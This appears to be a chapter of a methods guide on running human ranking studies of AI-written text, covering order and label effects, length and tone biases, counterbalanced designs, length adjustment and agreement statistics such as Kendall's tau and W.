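In both Nvidia projects, the justification usually started with the verdict, and in 2025 the guidelines required this. A rater who writes the verdict first has already decided and only has to defend it. Asking for reasons before the choice seems better for making raters think harder, though experiments on other tasks suggest that it can help or hurt, depending on what people are judging.

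Requiring a justification helped in a 2016 experiment by Tyler McDonnell and colleagues, who collected over 10,000 judgments on Mechanical Turk of how relevant web pages were to a search. Workers who had to copy out the passage that supported their judgment gave more reliable judgments, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time. The task resembles an accuracy check, because the evidence is on the page and a worker who looks for it may notice something they would have missed.

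Asking people to explain their judgments can make those judgments worse. In a 1991 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, students who analyzed why they liked or disliked strawberry jams before rating them agreed less with expert tasters than students who simply tasted and rated them. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with their original reaction. Something similar could happen with naturalness or overall preference, where a rater may notice that a text sounds wrong without being able to explain why.

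Raters should quote the deciding passage before they rank texts on accuracy or completeness. For naturalness and overall preference, they should rank first and explain afterwards. This advice is inferred from studies of how people judge web pages and jam, so a study that depends on it should test it in the pilot. Researchers can randomly assign raters to write before ranking, after ranking or not at all, then compare agreement within each group and how often each group catches planted errors. They should also check whether the same system wins in all three groups, because raters who write explanations can agree more simply by all choosing the reason that is easiest to write.

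## Controlling for position on the screen and for labels

Raters who favor a text because of where it appeared rarely know it, and they won't mention position in their reasons, just as the shoppers who chose among identical stockings didn't. Researchers therefore have to control for position when they lay out the task. The same applies to names and other clues about who or what wrote a text.

### How order can change a ranking

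A rater has nothing to compare the first text with, so it tends to become the standard for the rest. A decent summary looks better after a muddled one than after an excellent one. Raters are also more tired by the time they reach the later texts. A rater who reads four research proposals of about 2,000 words each will have read for more than twenty minutes before starting the last. If they skim it, they may miss its best idea and rank it too low for novelty, or miss its errors and rank it too high for accuracy.

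Drag-and-drop lists add another source of bias because the order in which the texts first appear can carry over into the final ranking. Suppose the list starts as A, B, C, D, and the rater thinks D is clearly best but has no firm view of the other three. Dragging D to the top produces D, A, B, C. A is then recorded as better than B, and B as better than C, although the rater never made either judgment. If every rater starts from the same list, A gets an undeserved advantage whenever a rater leaves these texts in their original order.

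When the ranking starts empty, as on the InstructGPT screen, raters must place every text themselves. But a rater with no firm view may still rank the texts in the order they appear.

### The swap test

The usual check for pairs is to show the same two texts twice, in reversed positions the second time. A rater with a firm preference picks the same text both times, but a rater who guesses also does so in 50% of pairs. The guessing rater picks whichever text is shown first both times in 25% of pairs, and whichever is shown second both times in another 25%.

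Koo and colleagues ran this test on people in addition to their 13-text ranking task. They recruited 75 workers on Mechanical Turk, divided them into groups of three and gave each group one question. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to that question in both arrangements, making 30 choices per worker and 2,250 in all. Workers had to open answer A before answer B, then choose one, and could not declare a tie.

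The result for order was 0.20, meaning that the average worker favored the same position both times in 20% of pairs. Guessing would give about 25%, so this figure doesn't show order bias, although Koo and colleagues include it in their evidence that people have biases too. It doesn't rule out order bias either, because they printed only the larger of the two position figures. These two invented raters would both score 0.20:

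| Rater | Same text both times | First-shown both times | Second-shown both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no opinion on 80% of pairs and guesses evenly | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Has no opinion on 20% of pairs and always takes the first text | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it shows that only the second rater has a position bias. The difference is zero for the first rater and 20 percentage points for the second. A study that uses the swap test should report both columns.

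Koo and colleagues' workers saw both arrangements of each pair within a single task, and all 30 pairs were answers to the same question. A worker who recognized a pair may have repeated the earlier choice to be consistent, which would hide a position bias. With long texts, showing each pair twice also doubles the reading, so it is better to give half of the raters one arrangement and the other half the reverse. This shows whether first-shown texts win more often overall, but not which raters have a position bias.

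### False majorities and irrelevant sentences

Koo and colleagues used the same design, with 75 workers per test, to study two other influences. In one test, they falsely told workers that most people preferred one of the answers. In the other, they added an irrelevant sentence about one of the systems, such as that it liked to eat oranges and apples. When they showed each pair a second time, they attached the sentence to the other answer.

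Workers followed the false majority both times in 47% of pairs and the irrelevant sentence both times in 35%, compared with about 25% expected by chance. These figures are much better evidence of bias than the figure for order. A rater with no opinion of their own would have to side with the majority about 69% of the time to follow it twice in 47% of pairs, since 0.69 × 0.69 is about 0.47. The same calculation gives 59% for the irrelevant sentence.

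It isn't clear why a remark about fruit should help an answer. It may have drawn attention to one side of the screen, or some workers may have assumed that the researchers had put it there for a reason. Either way, a ranking page should give the same kinds of information about every text. The majority result is a reason to hide vote counts, other raters' rankings and any order suggested by an automatic judge until the rater has finished, and to keep raters from discussing a set until everyone has ranked it.

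### Position effects in two other collections

Two other sets of pairwise choices suggest that position has little effect on which answer people prefer. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Its method gives each model a rating that predicts how often it wins, and jointly estimates how many rating points an answer gains from its position. Estimating both together helps because a simple count of wins in each position can mislead if stronger models wrote more of the answers in one position, as may have happened in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

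With human voters, position gave an answer an advantage of 2.7 points, with a margin of error of 2.4. This raises the answer's chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%, and it is small compared with the 50 points that separated the best model from the tenth best. With automatic judges, the advantage was 37.5 points, enough to move a model several places in the ranking.

Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, found no clear effect of screen position in spoken dialogue. Their raters listened to two recorded replies, picked the better one and briefly explained why. In the 1,602 comparisons that passed quality checks, raters chose the reply at the top of the screen 49.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 46.4% to 51.9%). Any bias is therefore unlikely to exceed about two percentage points toward the top reply or four toward the bottom one.

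Both results are averages over many people. If some raters favor the first text and others the second, their biases cancel out in the average but still add errors to the data.

Evidence from pairs doesn't settle whether position matters in longer lists. Two short answers fit on one screen, and a rater can go back to the first after reading the second. With four or more long texts, the rater has to remember the early ones while reading the late ones, and may also have to drag texts out of their starting order, which isn't necessary with a pair. Position had a large effect on shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings, but it should have less effect on texts that differ clearly. Researchers who use ranked lists should assume that order can matter and design the study so that no system benefits from it.

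### Balancing the starting order

Shuffling each list at random is the simplest precaution, and it is enough in a large study. In a small one, a system can still gain an advantage by chance. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two researchers each ranked ten shuffled sets of four, so each system would appear first in five of the 20 lists on average. But any one system had about a one in five chance of appearing first either at most twice or at least eight times.

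Counterbalancing removes this element of luck by using a planned group of orders equally often. For four systems, A to D, four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each system appears once in each position, so none is always read first or last. Each also comes directly after every other system exactly once. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) has only the first property, because B directly follows A in three of the four orders. If A's texts are excellent, B's will repeatedly look worse by comparison.

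With four raters and four prompts, the orders can be arranged like this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | ABDC | BCAD | CDBA | DACB |
| Rater 2 | BCAD | CDBA | DACB | ABDC |
| Rater 3 | CDBA | DACB | ABDC | BCAD |
| Rater 4 | DACB | ABDC | BCAD | CDBA |

Every rater uses all four orders, and every prompt appears in all four. A study with 40 prompts repeats the block ten times. With only three raters, each prompt misses one order, but each rater's own work remains balanced. Sets of three or five texts need twice as many orders as texts (six and ten).

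The letters in the table stand for systems and should never appear on the rater's screen. The page should relabel the texts for each set, for instance as 1 to 4 from top to bottom. If a system kept its letter throughout, a rater who disliked its first few texts would know which text to distrust in the next set.

Balancing the texts' positions on the screen balances the order in which they are read only if raters read from top to bottom. The instructions should ask them to do so, and the page can record when they open each text. Each rater should also get the prompts in a different order. Otherwise, everyone will judge the same prompts when they are tired.

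Counterbalancing spreads the effect of position evenly among the systems but doesn't remove it from any single ranking. Raters who start from different orders may therefore agree less. Giving everyone the same order would be the wrong fix, because a shared bias toward the top of the list would inflate agreement.

### Checking whether the starting order mattered

Researchers who save each starting order can test whether it affected the rankings without collecting more data. In a balanced design, each starting place holds texts of the same average quality. With four texts, those that start at the top and those that start at the bottom should therefore both finish at an average rank of about 2.5 if the starting order has no effect. If the texts from the top finish at 2.1 and those from the bottom at 2.9, the starting order has influenced the rankings.

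Researchers can also look for individual raters who change the starting order little or not at all. Four texts have 24 possible orders. If the starting order is random, a rater who ignores it will finish with exactly that order in about one set in 24. Ten of the 24 orders can be reached from the starting order with at most one drag, so the same rater will finish within one drag of the start in about 42% of sets. A rater who does so in 80% of sets probably isn't comparing all the texts.

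Koo and colleagues had language models rank four answers and used a simpler measure, counting how often the answer shown first also came first in the ranking. This should happen 25% of the time. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, put the first-shown answer first in all of its valid rankings. The four systems it ranked were nearly tied, with average places between 2.4 and 2.6. A person who clicks straight through shuffled lists would produce the same result, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the systems are equally good.

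### How an author's name changes a judgment

In an experiment reported in 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested how much readers' opinions of a story depend on who they think wrote it. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written the story. The paper appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making*, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

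Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (Il Foglio, 2026). They also gave higher ratings to stories labeled as human, regardless of who wrote them. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT stories falsely labeled as human, according to *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian news site iXBT. *Bot or not*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, describes the same two effects among 1,498 participants.

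The false labels made it possible to separate the two effects. If every label had been true, all the human stories would have had the more favorable label, and the AI stories' advantage would have looked smaller than it was. Any study that truthfully tells raters which texts a machine wrote has this problem.

Other experiments found a similar penalty for AI labels. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 of them, with 27,491 participants in total, in which people gave a text lower ratings when they thought a machine had written it. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which appears to describe the same research, the bias persisted even when the researchers tried to reduce it. Instructing raters to ignore the author is therefore unlikely to be enough.

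One reason may be that a label changes how people read a text as well as how they score it. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews an experiment in which people read identical metaphors attributed either to a famous poet or to a computer program. When a metaphor was attributed to the poet, they understood it faster, found it more meaningful and came up with richer interpretations, perhaps because readers who expect depth look harder for it.

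The penalty may affect opinions more than behavior. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a story labeled as human or AI-written and say how much money and work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the content but not their willingness to pay or the time they spent reading. Ranking studies collect only opinions, so the label could still bias their results.

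All of these experiments used creative writing, where readers may care more about the author than they would with a tax memo. Most also compared "human" with "AI", while a ranking study might reveal the names of competing models. Koo and colleagues tested how real model names affect automatic judges but did not test people, because they thought people were unlikely to be affected. The experiments with stories make that assumption doubtful, and a rater who pays for one chatbot or works for its maker has a reason to favor it. Hiding the names takes almost no effort, so there is little reason to show them.

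### When the style gives the author away

Removing model names may not hide which model wrote a text. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names even from the file names, but left style and content unchanged to keep the samples authentic. They acknowledge that experts may still have guessed which model had produced a sample. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

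A model's name inside a text is irrelevant to the quality of the work, so a researcher can replace it with a neutral word and record the change. The researcher can also use the same fonts, file types and page layout for every system, unless formatting is one of the criteria. Em dashes and first-person phrasing can also reveal the model, but they are part of the writing that raters are supposed to judge. If the researcher edited them out, the model would be better hidden, but raters would be ranking edited texts instead of what the models wrote.

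A study can measure whether raters can recognize an author. Sears and Weisberg asked readers to identify the author of unlabeled stories in two follow-up experiments. In one, 424 people were right 39.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, so they did notice some difference between the stories but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the other, 481 people were right 52.0% of the time, which is no better than chance. A wrong guess can bias a ranking as much as a right one, because the rater reacts to the author they have in mind.

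Those readers were members of the public. An expert who uses the same chatbot every day, or who has already judged 50 texts from the same four systems, may do much better. Researchers can check this by asking raters, after their last set, which model they think wrote each of a few texts and how sure they are. Asking earlier would encourage raters to look for clues while ranking.

If raters identify the models no more often than chance, loyalty to a particular model is unlikely to have affected the result. If they do better, the researcher can compare the rankings of raters who recognized a model with those of raters who didn't. If those who recognized the model ranked it higher, that suggests favoritism but doesn't prove it, since people who know a model well may also be better at judging its work. Raters may also have guessed that the text they liked best came from the model they admire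 most. To separate these explanations, the researcher can give new raters the same texts with true labels for some and false labels for others, as Sears and Weisberg did with their stories.

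## Detecting the effects of length, fluency and confident tone

Raters who don't know who wrote a text can still see its length, polish and tone. They notice these within seconds, while checking one date can take longer than reading the paragraph that contains it. Hosking and colleagues argue that raters look for shortcuts, and so tend to judge a text by how well it reads rather than whether it is right.

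Their own data fit this account. When several raters judged the same answers, they agreed much more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is complete agreement) than about factual errors (0.64), which are often harder to spot. Raters also worked fast. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt, which was sometimes a whole news article, and check each answer for up to ten kinds of error.

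In *JudgmentBench*, practicing lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two pieces of legal work and 4.7 minutes to score one against a checklist. Familiarity may explain some of this speed, because each lawyer compared the same three outputs in all three possible pairs. The paper also suggests that the lawyers may have saved time by favoring longer outputs.

### When a preference is a bias

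Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. A short answer says to use vinegar, and a longer one also gives the amount and the waiting time. A rater who prefers the longer answer for those details is being fair. The rater shows length bias if they like it even better after the writer adds a paragraph on the history of kettles, because the extra text makes it look thorough.

Whether a feature should raise a text's ranking depends on the criterion. Relevant detail should help on completeness but not on fluency. Smooth wording should help on fluency, and if it also raises the ranking on accuracy, that is a halo effect. A confident tone is useful to readers when the writer is right but misleads them when the writer is wrong, so accuracy raters should judge only whether the writer is right.

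Evaluators' preference for long answers matters mainly when the systems being compared write at different lengths, as they often do. In the English part of the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, Llama 3's answers averaged 320 words and GPT-4's averaged 200. In the Urdu part, which used newer versions, GPT-4o mini averaged 313 words and Llama 3.3 averaged 127. A preference for length would therefore have helped Llama 3 in English and GPT-4o mini in Urdu.

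### The tone experiment

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors raters find in it. They had five models write 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Some answers came from the ordinary prompt. For the others, the researchers added an instruction that raters never saw, asking for one of four styles:

- Hesitant: cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic.
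- Assertive: authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable.
- Simple: short words, as if talking to a child.
- Complex: long words and technical terms, as if from an expert.

As in the first experiment, one group of crowd workers scored overall quality and another marked errors, this time of seven kinds. A third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Their ratings confirmed that the hidden instructions had changed the style as intended.

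An instruction to sound confident might also cause a model to make more errors. The three researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The table compares their findings with those of the crowd workers. It excludes refusals, because the instruction to sound hesitant had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

| Style | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the request, raters | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
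|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

As the tone became more confident, raters marked fewer factual errors while the researchers found more. Raters marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in hesitant answers, but at only about one eleventh of it in assertive answers. Complex wording had no such effect on factual errors. Raters marked slightly fewer in complex answers than in simple ones, and the researchers also found fewer.

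Several raters judged each answer, and the study used the most common verdict. A rater who looked up a claim and found it false could be outvoted by others who hadn't. This helps explain why the raters' rates are so low overall, but not why the gap widened with confidence. For errors that take effort to find, it makes more sense to follow up every error that even one rater supports with evidence than to use the most common verdict.

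The researchers' rates come from small samples. Their percentages fit counts of 6 errors in 48 hesitant answers, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the rise in true errors could be due to chance. The raters' figures cover more answers, so their drop from 7.1% to 2.2% is less likely to be due to chance. Most likely, assertive answers contained at least as many factual errors as hesitant ones, and raters noticed fewer of them.

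The researchers who designed the experiment also provided the expert ratings used as its standard, and they could see each answer's tone while checking it. If they were more suspicious of confident answers, they may have found more errors in them. They acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. Independent checkers who saw each claim in neutral wording would have provided a better standard.

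The effort of looking things up can't fully explain the missed errors, because raters also missed repetition, which they could have noticed from the text alone. They marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For ordinary answers, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. The researchers' 10.5% amounts to only about six answers, but the gap raises the possibility that a confident tone makes readers less critical in general.

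### Why confident answers get higher scores

Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Different people rated style and quality, so one person's halo effect can't explain these correlations. The correlations still don't show that a confident tone causes higher scores.

Readers may instead find an answer more assertive because it is good. The question's wording makes this more likely, because readers judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and they may call an answer persuasive just because it is well argued.

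The hidden instructions also changed the content of the answers. When the researchers asked one model to write hesitantly about making sloe gin, it wrote that it knew little about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A low score for that answer would be fair. Hesitant answers also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner test would keep the facts fixed and change only phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

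Llama 2 13B's answers were more assertive than Command 52B's at the same quality score. If raters reward assertiveness, this would have inflated Llama 2's scores more than Command's.

### How much raters favor longer texts

In large collections of pairwise choices, people usually pick the longer text somewhat more than half the time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that length gave longer answers an average advantage of 41 rating points among Chatbot Arena voters. This is close to the 50-point gap between the best and tenth-best models, so it could change a model's place on the leaderboard. The effect on a single vote is modest, raising the chance of winning from 50% to about 53% under the paper's formula, or 56% on the usual chess scale.

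Du and colleagues found that raters preferred the longer of two spoken replies 56.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.6% to 59.3%. Mikhailov and colleagues found a rate of 60.2% for written answers in seven languages. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that better models also write more. The Chatbot Arena estimate does account for each model's overall strength, but a particular long answer may still have won because it contained more of what the voter had asked for.

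The advantage of longer answers grows only up to a point. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three raters compare each pair of answers, which came from 30 models in ten Indian languages. Raters slightly favored the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference exceeded 100 words. The researchers suspect that some very long answers contained gibberish because the models were weak in these languages. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar pattern in English, where quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem.

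In some preference data, chosen and rejected answers are almost the same length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) studied an existing collection of human preferences in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

People also often choose the shorter answer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collected 1.3 million human choices between long answers, most of them inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, and compared a sample of these choices with GPT-4o's verdicts. People had chosen the shorter answer in 248 (59%) of the 419 pairs on which GPT-4o disagreed with them. That figure excludes the roughly 69% of pairs on which GPT-4o and people agreed, so it is not an overall rate. If GPT-4o tends to favor long answers, its disagreements with people will include many cases in which people preferred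 the shorter one.

The size of the effect varies too much for one standard correction to suit every study. Researchers should measure it in their own data, starting with how often the longer text wins at small, moderate and large differences in length.

### Formatting, flattery and fluent mistakes

Other features of style also correlate with human preferences. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters favored answers that were easier to read (11 points) and more positive in sentiment (8 points), and disfavored formal ones (15 points). In the tone experiment, however, people gave higher quality scores to answers that others had rated as more complex, so researchers can't assume that simple or sophisticated wording will always have an advantage.

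After reading some of their raters' choices, Watts and colleagues noted that people preferred answers with good formatting, colloquial language and examples. They didn't measure how much each of these affected the choices. Formatting is the easiest to test because a program can remove bold type, bullet points and emoji without changing a word. If half the raters see the formatted version and half see the plain version, any consistent difference in accuracy rankings is a formatting bias. A difference in clarity rankings may be fair, since a numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow.

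An answer can flatter a rater through its content as well as its tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on correcting biases in reward models, cites earlier research in which agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of human preference. The risk is probably greatest on sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. In most ranking studies, raters judge answers to a stranger's question and have less reason to feel flattered, but those who share the stranger's mistaken belief may still prefer an answer that agrees with it. A pilot can test for this with a few prompts that state a false belief, each paired with one answer that politely corrects it and one that agrees with it.

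Errors in well-written text are harder to test for, because raters may not notice them. In a 2023 study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The preferred answers weren't necessarily the ones with errors, but Kabir and colleagues attributed the preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

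Jahan and colleagues estimated how well nine qualities predict which of two answers people choose. Coherence had a weight of 0.59, completeness 0.41 and factuality only 0.05. Programs measured all nine qualities, and factuality is hard to measure that way, so measurement errors may have lowered its weight. The result still fits the idea that people respond most to qualities they can judge while reading.

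### Comparing the remedies

Researchers can control for length and style when they produce the texts, when they collect judgments or when they analyze the results.

| Remedy | What the researcher does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Asks every system to write within the same range | The study no longer covers the models' usual answers |
| Matched pairs | Compares only texts of similar length | Fewer pairs remain, and their prompts may be untypical |
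| Edited versions | Changes the length or tone of a text and keeps its facts | Editing takes time and may change the content by accident |
| Separate fact-check | Has other people check the claims one at a time | The work is slow and covers only accuracy |
| Statistical adjustment | Estimates the result for texts of equal length | The estimate depends on assumptions and may remove real quality |

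A length limit should set a minimum as well as a maximum. Watts and colleagues capped answers at 300 words and still found a preference for longer ones, because one answer could be 300 words long and another only 100. Asking for 250 to 300 words would limit how much answers could differ in length. It would also change what the study measures, from which model people prefer to which model writes better at that length.

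Matching texts by length leaves them unaltered but can bias the sample. If one model usually writes twice as much as another, their lengths will match mainly on unusual prompts, such as requests for a haiku. In a ranking study, all the texts in a set must be similar in length, which is harder to achieve with four systems than with two.

Researchers can test for other biases with edited texts, just as they test for a halo effect with clumsy rewrites. They can pad a text with sentences that repeat its points to test for length bias, and add or remove hedging phrases to test for a bias toward confidence. A few edited texts are enough to detect a large bias, but they don't correct the rankings of the other texts.

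Separate fact-checking is the best remedy when accuracy matters most. One person lists each text's claims in plain wording, and another checks them against sources without seeing the text, so the checker can't react to its confident tone or length. Before combining the results, the researcher has to decide whether to count errors per text or per claim. If a long text has 4 false claims out of 40 and a short one has 2 out of 10, the long text has twice as many errors but half the error rate.

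### Adjusting for length

Statistical adjustment requires no new texts or judgments. Suppose models X and Y each answer 100 prompts, and raters choose the better answer to each. X's answer is longer for 80 of the prompts.

| | Pairs | Wins for X | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| X's answer is shorter | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All pairs | 100 | 60 | 60% |

X wins 60% of comparisons overall, but it has the longer answer four times as often as Y does. X wins 65% of the time when its answer is longer and 40% when it is shorter. If X and Y each had the longer answer half of the time and these win rates stayed the same, X would win (65% + 40%) / 2 = 52.5%. Most of X's apparent lead would then be due to length.

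The adjusted figure is also less certain, because half of it now depends on only 20 pairs. Its 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the original 60%, so the true adjusted share could be from about 41% to 64%. The data therefore provide little evidence of a difference between the models at equal length, but they don't show that the models are equally good.

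With more than two models, researchers usually fit a formula instead of splitting the pairs by hand. The method used by Dekoninck and colleagues adds a term for length, *L*, to each model's rating, *R*. In simplified form, if *P* is the chance that a rater prefers model A's answer to model B's, then:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = (*R*(A) − *R*(B) + α × (*L*(A) − *L*(B))) / 400

α measures how much length helps an answer and is the same for every model. A program finds the model ratings and the value of α that best predict the raters' choices. These ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long. Researchers can add similar terms for other features, such as readability or formality.

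This only works if each model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. If X's answers are always longer, we can't tell from the data whether raters prefer X or longer answers. The measure of length must also suit the data. Using a simple word count assumes that every extra word helps equally, but in the tone researchers' data, quality scores rose with length and then fell. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research on crowdsourced preferences in which controlling for length substantially changed the order of the models, so these choices can affect which model comes first.

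### When adjustment removes real quality

Judges may prefer a longer text because it covers more. *JudgmentBench* notes that in legal work, a good answer often covers exceptions and unusual cases that a weaker one misses. Among the study's outputs of known quality, the better ones were usually longer. To test how much length affected the judgments, the researchers regenerated the weaker output in some pairs to make it the longer one. Lawyers who had already taken part in the study then judged 300 of these pairs.

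The study estimates that about 66% of the better outputs' advantage over chance was associated with length. If a better output won 67% of the time, or 17 points above chance, about 11 of those points would be associated with length and 6 with everything else. If the weaker output were longer instead, the 11 points would count against the better output, and it would win about 45% of the time (50 + 6 − 11).

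This calculation assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else about the pair changes. But a regenerated output may also cover more points, which would give the lawyers a good reason to prefer it. The researchers therefore don't describe the 66% as length bias. Padding the original output without adding content would have distinguished between the two explanations.

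Removing the effect of length can also make predictions of people's preferences less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work on two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both lowered overall accuracy, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favored the longer answer.

A ranking that isn't adjusted for length can reward texts that aren't better in the ways that matter most. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the winners of pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, but that answers that did well in these comparisons tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. The extra length may still have made them more complete or easier to follow.

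Measuring useful content separately helps keep an adjustment for length from removing real quality. Before the study, the researcher lists what a good answer to each prompt should contain, and checkers count how many of those items each text covers. The adjustment can then include this count alongside length. If longer texts still win when both texts cover the same items, raters are more likely to be responding to padding or an impression of thoroughness. If the advantage disappears, they were probably rewarding the extra content. Some doubt will remain, because the list won't capture every kind of quality, such as a well-chosen example.

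Whether to adjust for length also depends on the criterion. Adjusting a completeness ranking makes little sense, because adding relevant information usually takes more words. Adjusting an accuracy ranking is easier to defend, because length alone does not make a text more accurate.

Researchers can also report both results. In the invented example, 60% is how often raters prefer X's answers as users would receive them, and 52.5% estimates how often they would prefer X if both models wrote the longer answer equally often. Someone choosing a chatbot may care more about the 60%, while a developer who wants to know whether X has improved or only become wordier needs the 52.5% as well. Researchers should decide which is the main result before seeing the rankings, or they may be tempted to choose the figure that favors the model they prefer.

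## Measuring agreement between raters

Raters who ignore length, tone and position can still rank the same texts differently, so a ranking study has to report how much its raters agreed. If three people rank four answers in unrelated orders, their average ranking represents none of them. Researchers usually summarize agreement in one number, but there are several formulas for it, and the same rankings can score 0.56 on one and 0.78 on another.

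### Agreement on the four answers

In the invented example, three raters ranked answers A to D for accuracy. Rater 1 gave the order A, B, C, D, rater 2 gave B, A, C, D, and rater 3 gave A, C, B, D.

The simplest measure is the share of pairs that two raters put in the same order. Raters 1 and 2 disagree only about A and B, so they agree on five of the six pairs. Raters 1 and 3 disagree only about B and C, so they also agree on five. Raters 2 and 3 disagree about both of these pairs, so they agree on four. In total, the raters agree in 14 of 18 comparisons, or 78%.

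*Kendall's tau* puts this count on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders):

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 0.67 for raters 1 and 2, 0.67 for raters 1 and 3, and 0.33 for raters 2 and 3, an average of 0.56.

*Spearman's correlation* uses the same scale but looks at how far apart two raters placed each text. If *d* is the number of places between them and *n* is the number of texts, then:

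Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The three values are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.67. Because the formula squares *d*, a text that two raters placed three ranks apart counts nine times as much as one they placed one rank apart.

*Kendall's W* covers all the raters at once. The researcher adds up the places each answer received, which gives 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 12 for D. If the raters had agreed completely, the sums would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12. If their orders had cancelled out, every sum would have been 7.5. *W* measures how close the sums come to the widest possible spread:

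*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *m* is the number of raters and *S* is the sum of the squared distances from the average of 7.5. For accuracy, *S* is 35, so *W* is 12 × 35 / 540, or 0.78.

The table adds the results for fluency. It also includes Krippendorff's alpha, calculated here by treating the ranks as ordinary numbers.

| Measure | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 78% | 67% |
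| Average tau | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Average Spearman | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Kendall's *W* | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69 | 0.51 |

*W* looks high partly because unrelated rankings don't bring it down to 0. Its link with the average Spearman correlation shows why:

average Spearman = (*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1)

Unrelated rankings have an average Spearman correlation of 0, so *W* averages 1/*m*, which is one third for three raters and one tenth for ten. A *W* of 0.64 is therefore much less impressive from three raters than from ten.

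To test whether raters agreed more than chance would produce, researchers compare *m*(*n* − 1)*W* with a threshold, which is 7.81 for four texts at the usual 5% level. The accuracy rankings give 7.0, which is below the threshold. The threshold is only approximate with so few rankings, but an exact count leads to the same conclusion, because three raters who ordered four texts at random would reach a *W* of at least 0.78 about 5.4% of the time. They would match or exceed the *W* for fluency about 15% of the time.

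Real studies have many sets, and the test scores from independent sets can be added. Ten sets with a *W* of 0.78 each would total 70, far above the threshold of 43.8. But passing the test only shows that raters weren't ordering the texts at random. With 50 raters and four texts, a *W* of 0.06 would pass, even though such raters hardly agree.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what raters did and whether they all judged the same texts.

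| Measure | Suitable for | Value for unrelated judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in the same order | A plain figure for readers | 50% without ties |
| Kendall's *W* | Several raters who all ranked the same full sets | 1/*m* |
| Kendall's tau | Two raters, or an average over all couples of raters | 0 |
| Weighted kappa | Graded choices or ratings, compared two raters at a time | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Many raters who each judged only some of the texts | 0 |
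| Rank-biased overlap | Long lists in which mainly the top places matter | Depends on the length and weighting |

Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

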